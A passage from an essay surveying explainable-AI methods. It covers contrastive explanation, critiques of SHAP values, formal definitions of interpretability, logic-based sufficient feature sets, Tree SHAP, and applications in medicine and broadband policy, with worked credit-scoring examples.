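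In a variant of the example, the match starts a fire only if someone has spilled benzine, and the listener already knows about the lightning. The original definition gives answers such as "lightning and no match", although the lightning was enough with or without the match. McAreavey and Liu repair Miller's definition in two ways, by building it on Halpern's later version or on a third one by Borner, and show that all three variants fit a common template. The repairs keep the contrastive part of Miller's proposal, but its answers depend on which account of ordinary explanation it is built on.

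### SHAP values as answers to a contrastive question

SHAP attributions add up to the difference between a prediction f(x) and the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues observe that one can therefore read them as a set of answers to the question "why f(x) rather than the average?". The average prediction is the foil, and each feature's share of the difference is part of the answer.

Their first objection is that there may be no case with the average prediction. If a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves 60% of applicants, the average is 0.6, which no applicant can receive. A foil should be something the person might have expected, and no applicant would expect an output of 0.6. The objection has less force for a model that outputs a score, since some applicant probably has a score close to the average. Even then, a refused applicant is more likely to have expected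 an approval than an average score.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the averaging inside the Shapley value. The amount a feature adds when it joins a group of other features is a small contrast between having it and not having it. With ten features, a given feature can join 512 groups, so its SHAP value is a weighted average of 512 contrasts. According to Miller's second finding, people do the opposite and pick out the contrast that matters.

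In an example from Miller, beetles of a certain species grow unusually long wings if they have either of two mutations, M₁ or M₂, and live at certain temperatures. By Peter Lipton's argument, people explaining why one beetle has long wings and another does not should prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings require it but do not require either particular mutation. This holds even if they know that the long-winged beetle's mutation was M₁. Kumar and colleagues argue that attributing part of the outcome to each of M₁, M₂ and the temperature conflicts with this way of explaining.

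Let v be 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones, and let the baseline be a beetle with neither mutation, living at some other temperature. If the explained beetle has only M₁, its wings are long only when M₁ and the temperature are both present, so by symmetry each gets 1/2. If it has both mutations, adding the temperature makes the wings long unless it is added first, so the temperature gets 2/3. Adding M₁ makes the wings long only in the order temperature, M₁, M₂, which is one of six, so M₁ gets 1/6, and so does M₂. The Shapley value therefore ranks the temperature first for the second beetle, as people would, but not for the first, where it ties with M₁.

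Whether we prefer temperature as the answer also depends on which beetle we compare with. If that beetle lives at the same temperature but lacks the mutation, the obvious answer is the mutation. The baseline in the calculation differs from the explained beetle in both temperature and mutation, so it cannot single out either as the answer.

Kumar and colleagues describe a remedy that Merrick and Taly proposed in 2019. An analyst chooses a reference group, and the attributions answer the question "why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is a member of that group. The foil is then the prediction for a particular input, and the analyst can choose the group to match what the person had in mind.

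The small credit model from earlier, f = 10a + 20ab, shows how much this matters. As before, a = 1 means a steady job and b = 1 means a guarantor. Suppose the bank approves scores of 20 or more. An applicant with a job and no guarantor scores 10, and the bank refuses her. Her attributions relative to each possible reference applicant are:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Share of a (has a job) | Share of b (has no guarantor) |
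|---|---|---|---|
| No job, no guarantor | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| No job, guarantor | 0 | +20 | −10 |
| Job, no guarantor | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Job, guarantor | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| Average of the four | 10 | +7.5 | −7.5 |

By the linearity axiom, the attribution relative to a group is the average of the attributions relative to its members. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the last row gives her attributions when the group is the whole data set and the foil is the average prediction. Her score equals that average, so the two shares cancel out, although she has been turned down for a loan. The bank approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor, and relative to them, the missing guarantor accounts for the whole gap of 20 points. Miller's fourth condition would also pick out the missing guarantor, since she and the approved applicants all have a job.

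A well-chosen reference group therefore answers the objection about the unreal foil, but only partly answers the one about averaging. If the group has many members, the attributions are again averages over many contrasts. If a single reference applicant differs in several features, the Shapley value still averages over the orders in which those features enter. Kumar and colleagues add that somebody has to specify the group, and that the resulting values still do not correspond to particular actions. A bank that wants to look generous could also exploit the choice of group. For example, if it compares our applicant with applicants who have neither a job nor a guarantor, none of the attributions are negative.

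### Convincing explanations that are false

The main criticism of Miller's approach is that an explanation can suit human habits and still be wrong. Parts of his own paper are open to this criticism. Miller writes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading her that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause. He suggests that if we want her to act in some positive way, it may be better to give a less likely explanation that she finds more convincing. He recognises that the explainer and the listener then have different goals, since she wanted to understand the decision. An explanation of this kind would be worse than none for an applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal.

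*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes how such explanations could cause harm. An explanation may be unfaithful, as when a bank cites an applicant's employment stability although its model does not use it. It may also be cherry-picked. In the paper's example, the bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but deliberately withholds the fact that she would also have been approved if she were a man. The paper also warns of an illusion of understanding, in which a doctor follows bad advice because the explanation, unlike the model itself, agrees with what she already believes. These are illustrations, not experimental results, but they are consistent with Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment, in which GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

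Miller's criteria offer some protection. His account of explanation as conversation includes the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, one of which is that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. The formal definition is stricter, because a feature the model does not use cannot be a cause of its output. Either rule would exclude the invented remark about employment stability. The woman's case is harder because everything the bank told her was true. Miller counts selection as part of good explanation, so the bank was not wrong merely to select what it told her. Whether it selected honestly depends on what she needed to know, and the bank has an interest in giving a narrow answer.

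In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller later argued that people often ignore a machine's recommendations or follow them blindly, and that explanations have not reliably solved this because people do not always engage with them. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which the machine provides evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending one. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses would see the findings for and against each one.

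This makes it harder to present only the convincing side, if the evidence is faithful to the data and the model. But the position paper argues for the arrangement without testing whether people decide better under it. The arrangement also suits the loan officer more than the applicant, who is not choosing between options but still needs to know why the bank refused her.

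## Transparency as a mathematical property

Miller's criteria can help a designer judge an explanation, but nobody can prove that a model meets them. Other researchers look for conditions on the model or its explanation that a mathematician can prove or a computer can check. They also have to say why a model that satisfies such a condition would be clearer to its user.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that existing definitions of interpretability are not "actionable", meaning that a designer cannot use them to work out how to build an interpretable model. This is a separate issue from whether an explanation helps an applicant decide what to do.

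### Agreement between a model and its reader

Their own definition compares the model with a particular user. Let m be the model, and let h be a function that represents how the user reasons. A translation τ turns the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to this user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

The left side is the model's output after translation. The right side is the answer the user works out from the translated input. Barbiero and colleagues call agreement between the two sides inference equivariance.

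Suppose a bank's model has two inputs, a and b, and approves a loan only if both are 1. The translation reads a = 1 as "has a steady job" and b = 1 as "has a guarantor". An applicant who believes the bank requires both will predict its decision correctly in all four possible cases, so the model is interpretable to her. Her brother, who believes a guarantor is enough, will be right in three cases and wrong about people who have a guarantor but no steady job. The definition allows degrees, so the model is partially interpretable to him.

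Barbiero and colleagues accept the surprising consequence that every function is interpretable in principle, because some h and some τ will always make the two routes agree. So the definition is only informative about a particular model once somebody has specified who h is. It resembles simulatability but sets no limit on the user's time, so a user who needed a hundred years to finish the calculation would still count.

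The user may also agree with the model without knowing anything about it. In the paper's running example, a model decides whether a digit is even, and the user does the same using what she knows about numbers. If the model never makes a mistake, her answers match its answers on every image, so it counts as completely interpretable to anyone who can tell odd from even, however obscure its workings. Poché and colleagues encountered this problem when their language models predicted a classifier's outputs mostly by solving the task themselves.

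Checking the definition directly means comparing the two routes on every possible input, and a model with D yes/no features has 2^D possible inputs. Barbiero and colleagues say that an image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels requires a table with more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is an exaggeration, since 2^100 is about 10^30 and the usual estimate for the number of atoms is around 10^80, but 10^30 rows are still too many to check. Testing a sample of inputs isn't enough, because agreement on the sample doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest.

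To shorten the table, they assume that a few intermediate variables C₁, …, C_K carry everything in the input that matters for the output. They state this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The assumption has two parts:

- K is much smaller than D, and I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), so the variables C tell us about as much about the output Y as the full input X does.
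- I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every raw feature Xⱼ outside C, so a person who already knows C would learn nothing more about Y from any raw feature.

With ten yes/no variables in place of a hundred pixels, the table shrinks from 10^30 rows to 1,024.

The user must also understand what the variables stand for. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of statements paired with a set of objects, where the objects are all those that satisfy every statement and the statements are all those true of every object. A translation is sound if it preserves this relationship. For example, translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it into "unum" (one) is not.

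According to a theorem in the paper, a person can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if such variables exist, with K smaller than D, and the translation is sound for all of them and for the output. The "if" half has a short proof, because K yes/no variables have at most 2^K combinations, which is less than exp(D). The "only if" half is doubtful, because its proof assumes that checking means going through a table. Knowing the form of a model can also shorten the check, without finding concepts in it. If m and h are both weighted sums of the D features plus a constant, agreement on D + 1 well-chosen inputs proves agreement on all inputs.

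Even if the assumptions hold, the short table covers only the step from concepts to output. Whether the model recognises "red" as the user does still depends on how it classifies every possible image.

A model can also give the right outputs with its concepts mixed up, a problem Barbiero and colleagues discuss as reasoning shortcuts. Suppose the variable labelled "job" in the bank's model tracks whether an applicant has a guarantor, and the one labelled "guarantor" tracks whether she has a job. The model still approves the right people, because its rule treats the two variables alike. But the bank would tell an applicant with a job and no guarantor that it refused her for having no job. They conclude that output agreement must be supplemented by a separate step that establishes what each concept means, either during or after training.

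### Designing a model for a particular reader

Four of the same researchers took the idea further a year later in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026). They start from the usual training problem of choosing the parameters that minimise a model's errors. They then require the model to be interpretable to a reader h, who may be an expert, a group of people or another AI system, and ask how to write this requirement so that a designer can deduce the model from it.

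Their method begins with premises about the reader and turns each into a symmetry, meaning a change that must leave something else as it was. (The absolute value |z| has a simple symmetry, since changing the sign of z does not affect it.) They work the method out for what they call a bounded formal user. This reader has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to such a reader if it meets three conditions:

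- Concept alignment: whenever a change makes a word apply more strongly in the reader's judgement, the model's score for that word also rises. If the reader thinks an enlarged apple is bigger, the model's "size" score must go up, though by how much does not matter.
- Dependence on concepts: a change that leaves all the shared concepts alone must leave the prediction alone. Turning an apple upside down makes it no less round, so the model must still take it for an apple.
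- Manageable form: the model combines the concepts with a type of function that the reader can reason about.

A symmetry can also describe a type of function. If the reader can only handle linear functions, the model must satisfy

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every concept value c and every shift δ. A straight line passes this test. The function c² fails it, because the right side comes to c² + δ².

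A designer can add a penalty to the training error for each violation of the conditions, or build the conditions into the model's structure. The penalty works with any model, but in Barbiero and colleagues' controlled tests the symmetries held only approximately, and only for data like the training data. A credit model with the conditions built in would first score an applicant on concepts like "steady income" and "heavy debts", then add up the scores with fixed weights, and nothing else about the applicant could affect the output. Dependence on concepts and a manageable form would then hold for every input. Concept alignment is harder to build in, and all the models trained on human-labelled concepts in the paper's comparison enforce it only through training.

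One of their experiments shows how alignment can fail. They took an image of a handwritten digit, made copies in increasingly strong red, and had three vision-language models compare the copies in pairs. The models often ranked them wrongly, and for two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, the answer could depend on which image was on the left. The ranking was perfect when the researchers instead used Moondream2's internal encoding to match each image to the nearest of a series of ordered examples. Moondream2 encoded how red each image was, but it did not use the word "red" as a person would.

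Steerling-8B is a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts. In one experiment, its next-word predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which is still too many for a person to inspect. Limiting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

Restricting a model to concepts usually costs accuracy, since the concepts cannot contain more information about the outcome than the input they come from. To recover what is lost, Barbiero and colleagues add a residual:

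f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

Here F is the interpretable part, c(z) are the concept scores for the input z, and r is an unrestricted function that makes up for F's errors. They train F and r so that r cannot influence what F learns. They also encourage the full model to respond to a change in a concept exactly as F alone would. On this basis they claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design.

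Their results do not support so strong a claim. They trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts. The model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one, meaning it predicted text much worse. Adding a residual, r, closed most of the gap. But r can respond to things that no shared concept captures, and whenever it does, the prediction can change while all the concepts stay the same, which the second condition forbids. Switching r off restores the condition but returns the perplexity to roughly that of the concepts-only model, so neither version has both the guarantee and the accuracy.

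In the paper's comparison of methods, SHAP satisfies none of the three conditions. Neither do linear models or decision trees, which many researchers regard as the standard examples of interpretable models. The reason Barbiero and colleagues give is that all these methods assume the input features are already concepts a person understands. This criticism is fair when the features are pixels, but much weaker for a credit model with features such as income and late payments, where a short linear formula could well meet all three conditions for a loan officer. SHAP has the further problem that it describes a black box without constraining it. Its failure to meet the conditions therefore reflects the opacity of the models it leaves unchanged, and does not show that its attributions are wrong.

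### Features that guarantee a prediction

A logical approach also leaves the model unchanged, but it imposes a strict condition on the explanation. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects that popular methods, including SHAP, offer no guarantees. For example, an explanation of why a bank refused one loan application may apply equally well to an application it approved.

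A logical explanation excludes this by definition. For a given input, a set of features is sufficient if every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. An input can have several minimal sufficient sets, possibly of different sizes. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of them, and irrelevant otherwise.

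Let a bank use the rule

f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃),

where x₁ = 1 means that the applicant has collateral, x₂ = 1 that she has a steady job and x₃ = 1 that she has a guarantor. The bank approves anyone with collateral, and anyone with both a job and a guarantor. Consider the input (1,0,1), an applicant with collateral and a guarantor but no job. Her collateral guarantees the approval. The other two facts together guarantee nothing, because without collateral the bank would refuse her. The only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}, and both the job and the guarantor are irrelevant.

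An applicant who has all three features has two minimal sufficient sets, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three are relevant for her. The bank would refuse her only if she lost her collateral and one of the other two, so the minimal sets that could change the prediction are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. It is a theorem that every minimal set that could change the prediction shares a feature with every minimal set that guarantees it, and that the two collections contain the same features overall. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

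This analysis is useful for readable models too. Suppose the bank draws its rule as a decision tree that tests for a job first and collateral second. The path for the applicant without a job reads "no job, has collateral, approve", although her collateral alone was enough. Marques-Silva cites evidence that such paths can contain any amount of redundancy, and concludes that so-called interpretable models need logical explanations as much as others do. This also matters for the experiment by Slack and colleagues, in which people did best with decision trees, because someone can follow a path correctly and still think the decision depended on both conditions when one was enough.

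Finding minimal sufficient sets is computationally hard for many types of model. Marques-Silva replies that one set can be found efficiently for decision trees and several other types, and that automated reasoning programs often solve very large problems that are intractable in theory. He says that for random forests, logical explanations have proved faster to compute than heuristic ones. He is one of the founders of the field and argues for it in his survey.

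### Irrelevant features with large SHAP values

The bank's rule is small enough to compute exact SHAP values by hand. Assume that the features are independent and that each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The conditional and marginal value functions then coincide, so the result does not depend on the choice between them. For the applicant at (1,0,1), v(S) is the share of approvals among all inputs that agree with hers on S:

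| Known features | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 3/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

With the same weights as in the three-player game, the SHAP values are

φ₁ = (1/3)(3/8) + (1/6)(1/2) + (1/6)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 5/12

φ₂ = (1/3)(−1/8) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(−1/4) + (1/3)(0) = −1/12

φ₃ = (1/3)(1/8) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(0) + (1/3)(0) = 1/24

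The three values add up to 3/8, the difference between her prediction of 1 and the average of 5/8. SHAP gives the missing job a negative value and the guarantor a positive one, though neither can affect the decision as long as she has collateral. This does not break the dummy axiom, because the job and the guarantor do change the output for people without collateral.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a mirror image of this example, with the zeros and ones exchanged, and prove that such cases exist for any number of features from three upwards. Their construction can be illustrated by a bank with a strict rule and a lenient rule, where anyone who passes the strict rule also passes the lenient one. An extra feature decides which rule applies. Suppose an applicant is judged by the lenient rule and fails. Whatever guarantees that she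 fails the lenient rule also guarantees that she fails the strict one, so the extra feature is irrelevant. But applicants in general do better under the lenient rule, so SHAP gives the extra feature a positive value.

Huang and Marques-Silva also give stronger cases, in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP value. One model outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. At the input (1,1,1,1) it outputs 0 because x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, and changing x₄ would not change the output. But the SHAP value of x₄ is 0.17, while the three relevant features get −0.12 each. The value for x₄ is large because, over all inputs, setting x₄ to 1 raises the share of positive outputs from zero to 3/8. They prove that similar cases exist for every number of features from four upwards.

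An existence proof does not show how common the problem is. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features, with 16 inputs each. The last column below gives the paper's counts divided by the number of function–input pairs.

| Finding | Functions with at least one such input | Function–input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
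| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The rankings ignore the sign of the values. Marques-Silva and Huang report percentages of functions, which make the problem look more common than it is for someone explaining a single prediction. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about one pair in ten, and it comes first in fewer than one in 600. These figures don't measure how often the problem occurs with trained models, because trained models are not Boolean functions picked at random.

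Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explainability, and all tools based on them, are "fundamentally flawed". The *Refutation* discloses that reviewers for the NeurIPS conference did not accept it. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a heavily revised version of the companion paper.

### A guarantee or an average

A defender of SHAP can reply that the two measures serve different purposes. A minimal sufficient set identifies which facts secured the applicant's approval. SHAP divides the difference between her prediction and the average among her features, so it matters how those features affect other people. If all we know about an applicant is that she has no job, her chance of approval drops from 5/8 to 1/2, and a negative value for the missing job correctly reflects this drop.

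SHAP values depend on the population. If 90% of applicants had collateral instead of 50%, the value of the missing job would shrink from −1/12 to −1/60, because few applicants would then need one. The minimal sufficient set would still be {x₁}, because it depends only on the rule and on this applicant.

This reply is a better defence of the calculation than of the way people have presented it. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early proponents of the Shapley value for explanations, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The axioms make this true if "influence" refers to the model's behaviour over all inputs. But a reader who has just received a decision will probably take it to refer to her own case, and the bank's rule is a counterexample to that reading. An applicant who sees a negative bar next to "no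 steady job" may conclude that she was barely approved, when her approval was never in danger.

Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that SHAP goes wrong because it considers every set of features, including sets that should not count. They add that a measure which respects relevance had already been proposed, but that its relation to the Shapley value was unclear. Changing the game can correct the scores without giving up Shapley's rule. Let v(S) be 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Suppose that adding an irrelevant feature made a set S sufficient. The enlarged set would contain a minimal sufficient set, and since the irrelevant feature belongs to no such set, S must have been sufficient already. Adding an irrelevant feature therefore never changes v(S), so the dummy axiom gives that feature a score of 0.

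For the applicant at (1,0,1), the corrected scores are 1 for collateral and 0 for the other two features. For the applicant who has all three, they are 2/3 for collateral and 1/6 each for the job and the guarantor. These scores are the Shapley values of the new game and satisfy all four axioms. The examples therefore show only that one value function fails to measure relevance, and the title of the *Refutation* is too broad.

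The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They give a feature no credit for raising the chance of approval from 60% to 99%, because 99% is not a guarantee. If the model produces a score rather than a decision, somebody must first choose a threshold. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones, such as an age of 20 with 30 years in the same job. Marques-Silva lists research that restricts which inputs count, and research that allows sets of features that secure the prediction only with high probability. The second approach relies on probabilities again, so somebody must still decide which cases to average over.

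### Could one definition serve everybody?

Barbiero and colleagues contrast their 2025 definition with Murphy's claim in the textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Mathematical definitions plainly exist, so whether Murphy is right depends on whether any of them can be universal.

If a universal definition is one that applies to any model and any reader, inference equivariance comes close, because it leaves h open for anyone to fill in. But it can't be used to judge whether a model is transparent until somebody has described the reader, and Barbiero and colleagues say that their definition is not universal. In the 2026 paper they go further and compare their premises with Euclid's postulates, which can be replaced to give a different but equally consistent geometry. They expect different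 readers to need different premises.

These three proposals support Murphy's claim as it applies to a definition that would give the same result for everybody. They do not prove his prediction that there will "never" be one, but there is good reason to believe it, because each proposal gets its precision from an assumption about the reader that no proof can establish.

Inference equivariance models the reader as a function that returns an answer for every input, with no allowance for fatigue. The Standard Interpretable Model allows for the reader's limits, but still assumes a fixed vocabulary and a consistent judgement of how far each word applies. People don't fit that description if they disagree with one another about what counts as a "steady" job, or change their own minds from one week to the next. Barbiero and colleagues accept that only studies with people can settle whether a set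 of premises suits its readers, but they argue that once the premises are fixed, checking a model against them requires no people.

The logical definition comes closest to being universal, because whether a set of features is sufficient does not depend on who is asking. For the same reason, it does not take into account whether the reader can understand or use the explanation. Few applicants could do anything with a guarantee based on sixty features, though it is as valid as one based on a single feature. Even a guarantee as short as "x₁ = 1, therefore approved" explains nothing to an applicant who does not know what x₁ records.

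## The case that SHAP can guide decisions

Marques-Silva and Huang reject SHAP because it guarantees nothing about an individual decision. Its defenders reply that it offers other guarantees, and that people in medicine, hospital computing and lending have found uses for its numbers. Their case is stronger when somebody needs to know what a model relied on than when they need to know what to change.

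### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right. When f is too complex to understand, the analyst describes its behaviour at the explained input with a simpler function g, which is a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the starting point when no feature is known. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods had this form. Among them were LIME, which fits a linear model to f's outputs around one input, and DeepLIFT, which works on neural networks. These methods could give different numbers for the same prediction, so a user needed some reason to trust one over another. Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that a good attribution should have:

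- Local accuracy: φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's actual prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the explained input gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its attribution does not fall.

They proved that only the Shapley value has all three, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the proof takes the value function as given and does not determine which one to choose.

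Local accuracy allows an applicant to check the bank's arithmetic. If the starting point is 50 and her score is 38, the attributions must account for all 12 missing points, so the bank cannot leave part of the refusal unexplained. Missingness is a weak requirement, and every method that Lundberg and Lee compared already met it. Consistency matters to anyone who compares attributions between two versions of a model.

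Saabas's older shortcut for decision trees lacks consistency. It follows an applicant's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output when the tree splits on that feature. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, show that it favours features near the end of the path. Suppose a bank gives 40 points to applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and nothing to anyone else. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 10. If the tree tests for the job first, the average for an applicant with both rises to 20 after that test and to 40 after the guarantor test. The shortcut therefore credits the job with 10 points and the guarantor with 20, although the score depends on both in the same way.

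Now the bank adds 4 points for anyone with a guarantor, and the retrained tree tests for the guarantor first. The average score starts at 12, rises to 24 after that test, and reaches 44 after the job test. The shortcut's credit for the guarantor therefore falls from 20 to 12, although the bank now values a guarantor more. SHAP's credit for the guarantor rises from 15 to 17, while its credit for the job stays at 15. A developer who tracked the shortcut's numbers would wrongly conclude that the revision had made a guarantor matter less.

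Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people would divide credit as SHAP does. They asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men in a story. The men had earned $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The second man answered four and the third none. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. Another 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a fever and a cough, when either symptom alone would have produced a score of 5. In both cases, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the competing methods.

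This is evidence that SHAP matches people's sense of how to share out credit, but not that it helps them choose an action. In the sickness example, the score would rise from 2 to 5 if the cough went away. A reader might expect it to fall, because SHAP gives +1 to each symptom.

### Exact values for tree models

For many models, software can only estimate SHAP values by sampling, so two runs on the same applicant can give different numbers. Lundberg and colleagues solved this problem for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, which they describe as the most popular non-linear models.

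The method starts with a simple way to run a tree when only some features are known. At each branching, the program follows the applicant's branch if the feature is known. Otherwise it takes both branches and weights their results by the share of training cases that went each way. Doing this separately for every group of known features would take far too long, so the fast algorithm, Tree SHAP, sends all the groups down the tree together. At each branching it records what proportion of the groups of each size go each way, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on group size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to work out the leaf's contribution to every feature's value. By linearity, the values for the whole model are the sums of the values for its trees.

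For a model with M features and T trees of at most L leaves and depth D, the work of computing SHAP values grows in proportion to T × L × D² instead of T × L × M × 2ᴹ. For example, one model that predicts kidney failure from 333 features has 2,300 trees of depth 5. Each tree has at most 32 leaves, so T × L × D² is at most about 1.8 million, whereas the number of possible subsets of the 333 features, 2³³³, has 101 digits.

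The result is exact for this way of filling in absent features, and an applicant who asks twice will get the same explanation. The method is also fast enough to explain every case in a data set, which the medical applications below depend on.

Lundberg and colleagues also extended the method to pairs of features, which partly addresses an earlier criticism. For the applicant with a job (a) and a guarantor (b) in the credit model f = 10a + 20ab, SHAP gave the guarantor a value of 10, which matched no actual change in the model's output. SHAP interaction values instead give 10 for the job by itself, 0 for the guarantor by itself and an extra 20 for having both. From these values, a reader can see that a guarantor helps only someone with a job. However, the explanation is longer, since ten features have 45 pairs.

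Lundberg and colleagues argue that a readable model can give a less accurate picture of the world than a more complex one if it cannot represent the true relationship between the features and the outcome. They took real medical records and simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, making the effect of body mass index more and more curved. The tree model relied on those two features throughout. A linear model could not represent the curve, so it also gave weight to features that did not affect the outcome. A doctor reading its coefficients would have mistaken those features for risk factors.

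The simulation supports using tree models with SHAP to study data. This argument is weaker for our applicant, because a bank that used the linear model would have scored her on those irrelevant features, and the model's coefficients would show this.

### Agreement with models that people can read

Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, responds to a different criticism, that nobody knows what SHAP values mean. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* he says we can check them against models we already understand. For a linear model, plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's values gives a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. For an additive model, in which each feature has its own curve, the plot reproduces that curve.

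The mathematics is short. Let the model be

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

and fill in absent features with the marginal value function. When feature i becomes known, its average contribution gives way to its actual one, and nothing else changes. Its SHAP value is therefore gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the data set, which is the original curve moved up or down by a constant.

This is the best argument for using SHAP to predict the effect of a change. In the earlier linear model, applicants who earned $40,000 and $50,000 had SHAP values of 0 and +5 for income. Neither applicant could tell from their own value what more income would do, but the difference of 5 points is exactly what the lower earner's score would gain from another $10,000. The same subtraction works for any additive model, however curved the gᵢ are, because the constant cancels out. An applicant who receives the whole plot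 can therefore read off the effect of a change, which she could not infer from her own bar.

The subtraction fails when features interact, because the effect of more income then depends on the rest of her record. Molnar admits that interactions make the interpretation "a bit tricky". But interactions are a main reason for choosing a model that needs SHAP, so the check works on the models for which people need SHAP least. The check does still refute the stronger claim that SHAP values are arbitrary.

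Molnar argues more broadly against what he calls explainability perfectionism. He thinks a method with known failures is still worth using if it does more good than harm overall, just as he thinks toasters are worth having even though one gave him an electric shock. That standard is reasonable, but he concedes that testing whether explanation methods meet it is hardly feasible, because it would take a representative sample of their real applications and a way to measure success. His own evidence, which he describes as anecdotal, is that different methods have usually given him a coherent picture of a model.

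### Risk factors and faulty records

Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on data from 14,407 Americans in an early 1970s health survey to predict their risk of death over the next twenty years. The SHAP values for systolic blood pressure reproduced the known point at which risk begins to climb. They also showed that a reading of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts in different people, with larger increases in younger people. A population average would have hidden these differences, and so would a single ranking of features, because some test results hardly affect the prediction for most people but dominate it for a few.

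Lundberg and colleagues' kidney model covered 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, and its SHAP values showed risk rising from a systolic pressure of about 125. Singling out blood pressure is useful because doctors can treat it, whereas they can't change a patient's age. Lundberg and colleagues add that controlling it may slow the disease in some patients, a claim that comes from medical research and could not have come from the model. SHAP showed whose predicted risk owed most to blood pressure, and a doctor who also knows that treatment works can use this to decide whom to examine first.

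SHAP's clearest success is in finding errors in data. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long an operation would take, then simulated three years of use. They applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction, so each feature's SHAP value measured how much that feature had helped or harmed accuracy. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the SHAP plot for room 6 jumped where the swap began.

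The same plots then revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The error attributed to general anaesthesia spiked briefly, which the team traced to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved the predictions at first but gradually began to harm them, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one procedure for the condition took.

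In these cases SHAP guided action without having to predict the effect of changing a feature. The engineers used it to decide where to look, and they could confirm the fault by opening the records. If the plot had been misleading, they would have lost an afternoon. A patient who changes her treatment because of a SHAP value has no similarly quick way to check it.

### Policy advice about broadband

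*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) uses SHAP to suggest how the United States might direct spending on internet access. The study covers 83,359 census tracts, small areas defined for the census. A tree model uses 65 features to predict how far each tract's share of households with broadband falls below the national median. The model explains about 53% of the variation between tracts in regions it was not trained on.

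Han then grouped the tracts by their SHAP values, so that tracts in the same group have similar reasons for their predictions. In one group, of 21,116 mostly urban tracts, low income and little education contributed most to the predicted shortfall, and Han suggests investigating subsidies and digital skills training there. In another, of 12,826 almost entirely rural tracts, rurality and age contributed most. Han suggests building networks in these tracts and teaching digital skills to older people.

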